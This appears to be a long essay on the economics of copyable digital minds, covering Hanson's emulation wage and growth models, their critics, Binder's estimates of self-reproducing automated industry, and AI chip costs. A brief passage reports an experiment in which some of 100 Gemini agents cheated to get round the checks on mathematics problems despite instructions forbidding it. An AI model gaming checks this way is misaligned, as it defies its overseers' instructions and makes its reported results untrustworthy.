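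Hanson told io9 that supply and demand can explain the price of work but not whether emulations would be slaves or free citizens. He thought slavery would offer little profit when wages were near subsistence, and that high wages had attracted slavers in the past. This is true of the average copy in a crowded trade, but less true of an original with a rare skill or a stolen copy whose training someone else paid for.

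### The growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a model he drew up in 2001, Hanson extended the argument from one trade to the whole economy. Yearly output is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

*A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Labour is *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human work and *U* is the work of digital minds.

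While computers are expensive, *U* is zero. Labour grows only as fast as the human population, and wages rise with output per person. Once a digital mind can earn enough to cover its hardware, investors start buying. They go on buying until one more mind earns only what its hardware costs for the year:

$$\text{wage} = P\,(i + d)$$

*P* is the price of the hardware, *i* the interest rate, and *d* the rate at which hardware prices fall. From then on the wage falls as fast as *P* does.

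The model's steady growth rate is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha' g_H + \gamma' d}{1-\beta-\gamma'}$$

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth of technology and *g*<sub>H</sub> that of the population. Before digital minds, α′ and γ′ are simply α and γ. Afterwards α′ is zero and γ′ is α + γ, because labour has become one more thing that factories make.

Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* 34.7 per cent. In percentages, the growth rates are:

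$$\text{before: } \frac{1 + 0.25(1.5) + 0.02(34.7)}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} = \frac{2.07}{0.48} \approx 4.3$$

$$\text{after: } \frac{1 + 0.27(34.7)}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} = \frac{10.4}{0.23} \approx 45$$

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The wage would halve every two years, so a job that paid $60,000 when digital minds first took it would pay less than $2,000 ten years later. The labour force would double about every ten months, because the number of minds has to grow fast enough to raise total output even as each one earns less.

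Growth speeds up for two reasons. Labour used to grow with the population, but now it gets cheaper along with computers, which makes the numerator of the fraction five times larger. The denominator falls by about half because extra output can now go into making workers as well as machines, and those workers produce more output.

The 45 per cent growth rate is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If each of the three exponents is a fifth larger, and technology grows a little more slowly to keep the starting rate the same, output doubles in less than six months. If some jobs still require humans, with an exponent of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months. If computer prices stop falling, growth after the transition is 1 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same as before. Almost all of the acceleration comes from cheaper computers, and chip rents in 2026 did not fall the way the model assumes.

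Some of Hanson's other assumptions hold growth down. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent, and technology improves at the same pace however large the economy becomes. In another version he tried, technology improves with experience, and growth accelerates without limit once machines take over enough of human labour's role to lower its exponent from 0.25 to just 0.24. But every version assumes that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

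Hanson also modelled computers taking over jobs one by one instead of in a sudden switch. If computer prices keep halving every two years, machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person grows 22 per cent a year, and that people's advantage over computers is only three times greater in the last jobs taken over during those four years than in the first.

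*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models smaller changes over a shorter period. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. People still do most of the work, so the scenario describes an economy partway through Hanson's transition.

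### The Age of Em and its critics

*The Age of Em* describes in detail a society based on the argument that copying workers would lower pay. Hanson guessed that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent without assuming they did. Critics mostly accept that copying would lower pay, but dispute the further conclusions Hanson draws from it.

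The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, asked why employers who could copy anyone would choose ordinary people rather than the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such minds, he argued, would behave very differently from the emulations in Hanson's book. When a reader suggested in the comments that humans would control emulations and select docile ones, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and gave shareholders' limited control over public companies as an example. Docile workers would probably make wages fall faster, so Caplan's objection weakens Hanson's description of emulations' lives far more than his wage predictions.

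Caplan also doubted that poor emulations would be comfortable. Hanson expects them to be free from hunger, pain and dirt, but an owner could threaten them with those things. Hanson argued in his book that pain must be a poor motivator for advanced work, because employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan's answer is that free workers would quit if employers tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution worked on them. The legal difference between owned and self-owning minds therefore matters a great deal, even though both earn the same fee, because only self-owning minds could quit.

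Caplan thought the craziest claim in Hanson's book was that the economy would double every month. He argued that zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that emulations do badly would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. The 2001 model cannot settle this because it leaves out the time it takes to build things. Another reader wondered what such an economy would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications.

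Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, accepts the wage argument but doubts that anyone would want so many human-like workers. In the 1980s people expected to phone an artificial travel agent and chat to it, but they got websites, which don't require small talk and can't be offended. Emulations would resent constant monitoring as office workers do, and their employers might feel bad about keeping a trillion minds on subsistence pay. Dourado therefore expects specialised tools to win. Hanson's remark to io9 that employers still pay far more to hire people than to rent machines counts against this, because it implies that general workers still create more value than tools. The artificial agents of 2026 weaken both positions, since they can take on a whole job and don't need to be treated politely. Dourado's objection is a good reason to expect few emulations, but agents that anyone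 can copy could still push wages down.

One of two further problems Scott Alexander raised in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* is that employers would edit their workers. Hanson expected emulations to suppress sexual desire if it got in the way of work. Alexander thought employers would go further, giving workers a permanent dose of simulated stimulants and then controlling what they find rewarding, until they could not want anything except their current task. He feared this would end in an "Ascended Economy" of companies that trade with one another and serve no human purpose. When a reader of Caplan's review proposed deleting self-awareness, Hanson replied that no one knows of a part of the brain that could be removed while leaving the rest working. This is a fair answer to drastic surgery, but it is less convincing about stimulants, which already work on ordinary brains.

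The other problem was that Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI. He had asked veteran AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, so he concluded that human-level AI would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson was setting aside large surveys of researchers, who generally expected it within fifty years. Alexander was right, since companies already sell the work of artificial agents and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument still holds, because it depends only on workers being copyable. But Hanson's predictions about loyalty, boredom and the fear of deletion are based on human psychology and may not hold for artificial agents.

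### Copy families and workers who last a day

Copies of a few people might fill whole professions. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations could take almost every job, particularly if scanning a brain costs much more than copying an existing emulation. The early emulations would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers could check. Small differences in skill would also matter more. Copies of a lawyer who is 2 per cent better than her rivals could take on nearly every client in the country, while a human lawyer is limited by her working hours.

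Members of a copy family would have reasons to cooperate. Lenders could refuse loans to every copy of someone who had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. Hanson told io9 that families might negotiate and invest for their members, and coach them using the experience of millions of similar lives. He wrote in 1994 that some families might be very loyal and others might fight constantly.

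Many copies would not live long, because emulations use hardware even while they rest. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen uses 24 hours of hardware, while a copy that ends after eight hours of work uses only eight. If processing costs $9.70 an hour, this reduces the cost of a working hour from $29.10 to $9.70. Hanson thought the saving was so large that most working emulations would be these short-lived copies.

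Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves a copy the next morning, has it operate until it tires, ends it, and loads the rested copy again for the next patient. In a more elaborate version, the original spends every day on holiday, and each morning the employer makes a thousand copies that work for 24 hours and then end. All of them remember a life of almost continuous leisure, yet 99.9 per cent of the minds are working at any moment. Tasks might last about an hour, since people lose roughly 0.1 per cent of their mental performance per minute of work and regain 1 per cent per minute of rest, according to research that Hanson cites.

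It is uncertain whether anyone would agree to become a copy that ends while other copies carry on. Hanson compared this to forgetting a party because one was too drunk, and expected the economy to favour people who see it that way. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey did not cover a copy that ends while others continue, which may well feel worse to the copy. Hanson suggested that some copies could retire to a very slow and cheap life instead of ending.

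A digital worker who is shut down each evening loses that day's memories. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested switching off an emulated chef as soon as it had written the recipe, Hanson pointed out that in many jobs people gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. A law firm might therefore keep one long-lived copy who knows the client and make a hundred short-lived ones to read documents. Today's artificial agents mostly work like the short-lived copies. Each session starts from the same trained model, and the agent loses whatever it learned unless someone saves notes.

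### Training once and keeping to a common speed

Selling trained minds would resemble selling software, and Hanson expected families to charge well above the cost of an extra copy to recover what they spent on training. If a trade paid well but no emulation knew it, investors would lend a copy the money to learn it. Low wages would also make some labour-saving tools not worth buying. A program that saves a tenth of a lawyer's time is worth up to $6,000 a year when she earns $60,000, but only $1,000 when she earns $10,000.

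Theft would be a constant danger, because someone who stole one copy could run a million. Hanson expected emulations to be wary even of travelling as data. He told io9 that some might instead offer themselves as "open source" workers whom anyone could copy for any task. Even one good open-source lawyer would bring the price of contract work down to little more than the cost of running her, since nobody could charge extra for her training.

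Because a mind's cost rises roughly in line with its speed, running faster barely changes the price of a piece of work. Hanson therefore expected most minds to run at speeds that match whatever they deal with. A mind that controls a tiny, fast machine has to run faster than one that steers a supertanker. A manager running at ten times the speed of her staff could give each of ten people as much attention as they could use.

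He thought office workers might typically run at a thousand times human speed, because minds would become less able to adapt after perhaps several centuries of experience, and the most efficient career would fit within one doubling of the economy. At that speed, a month contains 83 years of experience. These workers would have to live close together, because a signal takes at least 6.7 thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, which would feel to them like nearly seven seconds. A one-hour flight would feel like six weeks. Groups running at different speeds would find conversation with each other tedious and would soon have different cultures.

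### Whether copies might act as one organism

Shulman argued that copies might stop acting as separate individuals. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. Such a group could save its members at their most alert, then use a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply output several times for jobs of under an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil and delete the rest. Its members could agree to limit the number of copies, which would keep the group's prices up without patent protection.

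Shulman argues that competition would favour these groups even if few emulations began with such attitudes. If lawyers' pay only covers their hardware, a group whose copies do 20 per cent more work on the same chips can offer $12,000 for hardware when other lawyers can afford only $10,000, so the group would replace them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that contracts and property could deliver most of these gains more cheaply. An emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for itself. A family already needs property law to protect it from theft by other families, so applying the same law among its members costs little extra. Keeping everyone's values identical could be expensive. Values are shared closely within a single brain, less within a firm and still less within a nation, and Hanson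 saw no reason to expect emulations to be different.

He also thought that a group relying on one master copy would innovate less. If a thousand copies adapt to a thousand different jobs, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that does best on average may be worse at every job than the copy that specialised in it. He conceded that workers copied from the same intensively trained mind would find it a little easier to work together, but he did not think this advantage would extend to a whole economy.

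*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which DeepMind set 100 agents, all running the same Gemini model, to work on 71 mathematics problems and let them share findings. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to get round the checks would earn no credit, but some cheated anyway. This is some early evidence that a common origin does not make workers reliably serve their group's purpose. It could even make matters worse, because every copy shares the original's faults.

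Hanson's alternative also has a working version, an artificial marketplace described in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. Agents bid for the chance to act, and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time they take on specialised roles. The researchers have used it for mathematics, finance and the design of computer hardware. Their work shows that prices can coordinate agents without shared loyalty, though virtual money is much easier to police than real property.

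### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A striking example of mass copying came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents reportedly found a proof for one of the great open questions in mathematics (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). The job took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years at a human's 2,000 hours a year. No university could hire 10,000 mathematicians for less than four days. The agents were not paid, so apart from training and the people in charge, their labour cost only what it took to run them.

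An employer who can order 10,000 workers still has to get them to work together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AI as general as a human mind may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in October, make coordination the main question. They distinguish competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from agents' ability to cooperate. They think rapid gains in competence have changed the economy little, partly because companies compete as organisations and most tests measure agents working alone.

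This matters for Hanson's argument because copying adds competent workers but doesn't by itself help them coordinate. If the ten-thousandth agent mostly repeats what the others have already tried, it adds little, and employers will stop buying copies well before everyone's work is cheap. If agents coordinate better than people do, companies could become far larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the cost of managing people limits the size of firms. A firm stops growing when organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result from outside. Imas writes that AI beyond a certain threshold could break this limit. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or firm size.

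## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Copying a digital mind takes minutes or hours, but each copy needs factory-made chips to run on. How quickly pay falls towards running cost therefore depends on how quickly industry can expand. Hanson's growth model leaves out construction time, so it is little help in estimating that speed. Chip plants take years to build, and they need steel, power stations, cranes and people.

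Workers are the hardest input for industry to increase. If the United States built twice as many factories next year, nobody would be free to work in the extra ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes this point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the rest only replaces what has worn out.

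*Closed production* is an industrial system that makes all its own inputs, including its workers, without human labour. It can use spare steel and machinery to build another factory, along with the robots and computers to run it. That factory adds to the supply of steel, machinery and workers for the next one. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production in this way would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. The system can grow by making more of what it already makes, without new inventions.

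### A two-good economy

The *self-reproduction rate* is the fastest rate at which closed production can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it from a list of what each industry needs from every other, which economists call an input-output table. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

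The calculation is short for an economy that makes only machines and energy. "Machines" here include the robots and computers that do the work.

| To produce one unit a year of | Machines consumed | Energy consumed | Machines installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

A tenth of the installed machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year, which takes 10 units of energy. Machine-making consumes 30 of the machines and energy production consumes one, leaving 69. The installed stock is 90 machines, 50 for making machines and 40 for producing energy, and nine of them wear out each year. Replacing those leaves 60 new machines to add to the stock, so the economy grows at 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67 a year. Because the new machines start producing straight away, growth compounds continuously, and output doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.67, or 1.04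 years.

Now suppose that every installed machine needs one human operator and that the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year. There would be too few new operators to run even one of the 60 spare machines. Since the machines would stand idle, it would make more sense to produce consumer goods instead. Rich countries today are in roughly this situation.

Energy accounts for very little of the output in this example, but producing it takes almost half the machines. If a unit of energy needed eight installed machines instead of four, the stock would rise to 130 machines, and 13 would wear out each year. After replacing those, only 56 new machines would be left to expand the stock, so growth would fall to 0.43 per year and doubling would take 1.6 years.

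With hundreds of industries, the same accounting becomes

$$x = A x + D x + g\,B x$$

where *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* records the goods each industry consumes per unit of output, *D* the equipment it has to replace and *B* the equipment it has installed. Von Neumann's rate is the largest *g* that satisfies the equation. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate, which in the small example is ten units of energy for every hundred machines.

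### The estimate for American industry

Binder applied this method to official American data in a series of essays. The first, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), used 2017 tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, along with figures on each sector's equipment and how fast it wears out. He included about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings and about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power supply. He kept every production method the same and changed only who does the work.

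He then added two industries to make the replacement workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all hours, so it does the work of about four people and pays for itself in roughly six weeks. For the thinking, he used Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. An eight-chip server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and can replace 130 people, since each person works only about 2,000 hours a year. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server pays for itself in under three weeks.

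| Growth rate per year | Plants used as now | Plants staffed day and night | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute at estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Robots and compute ten times dearer | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The middle column allows time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, as in a wartime emergency. The right-hand column allows for no stoppages, so Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

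Paying for robots and compute reduces growth only slightly. Even in the bottom row, where minds need 10¹⁶ operations a second and robot bodies cost $300,000, output doubles in about a year and a half with plants staffed day and night. These figures suit artificial agents much better than emulations, because the hardware to hold an emulation's memories could by itself cost far more than the bottom row allows.

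In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction rises from under 5 per cent of output to almost 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Robot-making accounts for 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. A society of digital minds expanding at full speed would therefore put most of its effort into buildings, metal and machine tools, and very little into making digital minds.

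The result isn't specific to the United States. With coarser tables and free labour, Binder gets 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. The average across 16 countries is 0.54, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he considers unreliable.

### Construction delays and consumption

A factory produces nothing until it is finished, so construction time slows growth. In the two-good economy, growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 if new machines took six months to come into use, and to 0.41 if they took a year. A delay forgoes more production in a fast-growing economy because the same materials could have been multiplying elsewhere. At a growth rate of 0.79, capital tied up for two years could otherwise have grown almost fivefold.

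Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait between committing materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and doubles the capital that mining and fuel extraction need.

| With plants staffed day and night | Growth per year | Doubling time |
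|---|---|---|
| Robots and compute at estimated cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row comes from a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Its result depends on how much they care about the future, which a production table doesn't show. As a rough illustration, if people in the two-good economy consume half of the 60 spare machines' worth of output, growth halves to 0.33 and doubling takes just over two years. In his August article, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months when half of output is reinvested. Consumption would then also double every 20 months.

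Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for output to double at least three times. He also expects rivalry between countries to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, the one that reinvested everything would produce twice as much after two years as the one that reinvested half.

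Such fast growth would also raise the running cost of a digital mind by raising interest rates. Nobody would lend at 7 per cent if building factories returned 59 per cent. At 59 per cent, interest on the $38,000 that a kilowatt of data centre capacity cost in 2026 would be about $22,400 a year, compared with a total yearly cost of $8,500 at 2026 interest rates. Chips would be abundant, but unless they also became cheaper to make, the lowest pay that would cover a digital mind's running cost would stay well above its 2026 level for as long as the boom lasted.

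### Getting there from today's economy

The United States could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates the quickest route from the present mix of industries to the fastest-growing one, using 71 sectors. He holds consumption at today's level and measures progress by the output of utilities, since everything needs energy.

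| Years after full automation | Plants used as now | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Energy output doubles | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Energy output quadruples | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Energy output grows eightfold | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes longer because the sector is already large and needs a lot of equipment. With realistic construction delays, its first doubling in the right-hand column takes about four years instead of 2.4. Converting offices and shops to industrial use would save a few months at most, since most of those buildings are in use and their materials are mostly unsuitable for factories.

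The time it takes output to double depends only weakly on the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national output into a separate automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its own growth soon far exceeds the initial investment.

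These timetables start when machines can do every job, and they assume that a planner then directs all investment perfectly. Real investors would lose time backing the wrong factories. The robot numbers also look optimistic if present trends continue. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year, whereas *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts from an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. According to Epoch AI, established kinds of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that rate, growing from 10,000 to 20 million would take eleven doublings, or nine to fifteen years. But Epoch AI also thinks factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and the robot industry may be much larger by the time Binder's model begins.

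Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, include the period before full automation and expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, so that people with little training could do skilled work. It might talk a novice through wiring a switchboard. Output could rise a good deal, but the number of workers would still limit it. In the second, robots build more robots and the factories that make them, and the number of robots doubles about once a year, which is close to Binder's rate.

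The third and last stage would use tiny machines that build things atom by atom. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every week and the natural resources that would limit it. Nobody has built the tiny machines, so this stage deserves much less confidence than the second, which relies on processes that factories already use.

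### Energy and raw materials

Energy is the tightest constraint on Binder's economy even after the build-out. In the fourth part of the series, he calculates each industry's payback time, the time it needs to produce as much of its own product as was used to build it. No economy can grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. With present fuels, payback takes about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity and 10 for compute. If solar farms of the current kind supplied all the power, electricity's payback time would be nearly 1.6 years. That alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, and the other industries' needs would lower the cap to 0.48.

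Even if energy were free, the fossil-fuel economy's maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit it. These rates are higher than those in the first essay because by this stage Binder has removed offices and other things that only human workers need.

Binder also considers how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as was used to build it if engineers designed it to last one year instead of twenty-five. Robots would unroll panels of thin plastic film across the ground. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system could generate that much energy in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and some delays, he finds that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in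 tests. He does not calculate a similar limit for chips and robots, whose supply chains are much longer. The calculation therefore gives a physical limit for one industry and is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy would grow.

Minerals are a smaller problem than energy. Mining makes up about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Copper is the most worrying common metal. The ore miners dig was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent today. It might be down to 0.25 per cent by the time the economy is five times its present size, and each tonne of copper would then need twice as much mining equipment. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

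Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of factories, machines and buildings by present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity from nuclear plants, the growth rate would be 0.50 before accounting for construction delays. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage it would be 0.45, though four hours of storage would not power a factory overnight. The 0.59 in the earlier table includes only a doubling of mining and fuel costs, so it is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder accepts that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

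A deeper objection is that doubling the number of factories may not always double output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces forecasts that assume it does to the AK model, in which output is capital multiplied by a constant. The essay also predicts faster growth from AI, but its forecast is orders of magnitude lower. In Hanson's 2001 model, doubling every input less than doubles output, so full automation speeds up growth only if computers keep getting cheaper.

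Binder's assumption is the more realistic one for the first few doublings. A second, identical steel mill makes as much steel as the first if it has ore, power and a site. After ten doublings the economy would be a thousand times larger, and good sites and rich ores would be scarce enough to earn their owners large rents. The growth rate would probably be much lower by then.

### Recipes designed for people

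Binder argues that his estimate is too low because American companies in 2017 chose their production methods to suit human workers and human wages. In the third part of his series, he removes the offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs that a robot workforce doesn't need. Growth with construction delays then rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. This is the safest of his adjustments, since workers that run in a data centre have no use for offices.

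Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would speed growth further by freeing materials. When the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years is a waste, because it makes up a negligible part of industry for most of its life. Old methods might also come back. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which suits an economy where robots do a person's work for about 8 per cent of the wage. The self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 as companies replaced workers with machinery. Taking everything together, Binder estimates a rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

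The evidence for the upper part of that range is weak. Only 97 of the 398 products are similar enough across the decades to compare, and for many of those Binder has to use inflation-adjusted sales instead of tonnes. The tables could also hide bottlenecks, and even a small sector can stop everything if money cannot speed it up. They put the most advanced chips in the same sector as the simple ones in washing machines, although only a few companies can make the advanced chips or the lithography machines that print them. When readers raised this, Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total to hold it back, but conceded that he had not studied the question in detail.

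### Work that resists automation, and rules against it

All of these rates assume that machines can do every job in the chain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical study of automated research, finds that if the share of work that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the limit and growth slows, even though productivity on the automated tasks rises sharply.

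Binder replies that people whose jobs are automated can move to the jobs that remain. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59, that would take about five years, and he expects digital minds to have automated the last tasks by then. If humans had to do one task in five, production would run out of workers in less than three years. His reply also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. An accountant could easily learn to stack shelves but would need years to learn to repair lithography machines.

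Binder is less worried about slow adoption, because companies have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. He thinks digital workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled immigrants than like the railways, since employers can give them existing jobs without rebuilding everything around them. This argument is more convincing for office work than for a mine or a chemical plant, where robots have to be in place first. But he is right that a slow start would only delay compounding growth.

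Regulation could do more than postpone self-reproducing industry. A government might refuse permits for robot factories or require human staff. A country that allowed the factories would have to buy advanced chips until it could make its own, and the few places that make them could refuse to sell. Binder expects the factories to go to whichever state or country allows them, and other governments to want the profits too, but this underestimates how much a newcomer would depend on chip suppliers. Bans would probably hold for as long as the chip-making countries agreed with one another. Once several countries had complete industries of their own, one country's ban would do little to slow the rest.

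One reader of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the series, commented that the analysis establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because an input-output table can show that steel and concrete don't prevent yearly doubling, but it contains no information about when AI will be able to install an electrical transformer or whether voters will allow it.

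### What still needs people in late 2026

People still organise every stage of robot production. Zaccone and colleagues give a simple test for when that changes. They divide the number of new robots that one robot's work adds each year by the fraction of robots that retire each year:

$$P = \frac{r}{\delta}\,e^{K a}$$

The last factor, in which *a* is the size of the robot population, allows robots to become more productive as their numbers grow, and is close to one while there are few. If robots last ten years, a tenth of them retire each year. If each robot adds 0.05 new ones a year, *P* is 0.5 and the population would shrink without human-run factories. At 0.15 a year, *P* is 1.5 and the population would grow unaided. Production would still not be closed unless robots also ran the mines, chip plants and power stations.

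The machinery is mostly good enough. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for half a century, and that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These machines lacked a cheap, skilled controller, but AI-controlled arms can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Prices still need to fall. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, but capable full-sized models cost low hundreds of thousands of dollars, several times the $30,000 in the growth model.

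Data-centre repair is probably closer to automation than any other job that keeps digital minds running. Software can already detect a failing chip and move its work elsewhere. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly in only three of the 419 interruptions. Someone still has to replace dead servers, but standard racks and flat floors make this a much easier job for a robot than most repairs. Fixing leaking coolant pipes and damaged cables will take longer to automate.

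Chip plants still depend on people, although hardly anyone touches the product. Overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines, and software decides where each wafer goes next. But technicians install and repair the machines, and engineers spend months adjusting a new plant until enough of its chips work. Robots could shorten that period but not eliminate it, because each adjustment means waiting for another batch of wafers. The plant also depends on many specialised suppliers whose own workshops employ many people. For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the number of AI chips more than a shortage of staff does.

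Building power stations is the furthest from being automated. A finished solar farm needs few staff, but every building site is different, and people still drive the excavators, weld the pipes and connect the cables. Permits also slow construction, and as of 2026 manufacturers of turbines and transformers have orders booked years ahead. Having more digital engineers to design the plant does not shorten that wait. Binder leaves permits and equipment waits out of his long-run estimates, on the grounds that an automated economy could drop the paperwork and would build more turbine factories.

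## What stays scarce and who is paid for it

Robots that built more turbine factories would shorten the wait for turbines, but they would not necessarily make compute cheap. Wages are a small part of the price of an AI chip in 2026. Most of the price is profit, which automation would remove only if it also brought in competitors.

### Where the price of a chip goes

Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of this. Packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, costs another $1,100, and the processor makes up less than 15 per cent of the total. Nvidia's margin on the bare chip is about 80 per cent, which implies a price of roughly $32,000.

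These figures leave out research and software, but Nvidia's accounts include both. In the three months to late October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion. It spent about $29 billion making its products and $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration, which left an operating profit of $77.5 billion.

Nvidia's suppliers are very profitable too. The Korean memory maker SK hynix kept 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, kept 51 per cent in 2025, while pay and benefits took 10 per cent of revenue and depreciation of plant and equipment took 18 per cent (TSMC, *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*).

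The table follows $100 spent on Nvidia hardware through these companies. It assumes Nvidia's manufacturing costs divide like the late-2025 average for AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at 63 per cent memory, 28 per cent processors and packaging, and 9 per cent everything else. It also assumes all the memory earns SK hynix's margin. The split is only approximate because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and whole servers.

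| Where the $100 goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's operating profit | $66.90 |
| Nvidia's research, sales and administration | $7.90 |
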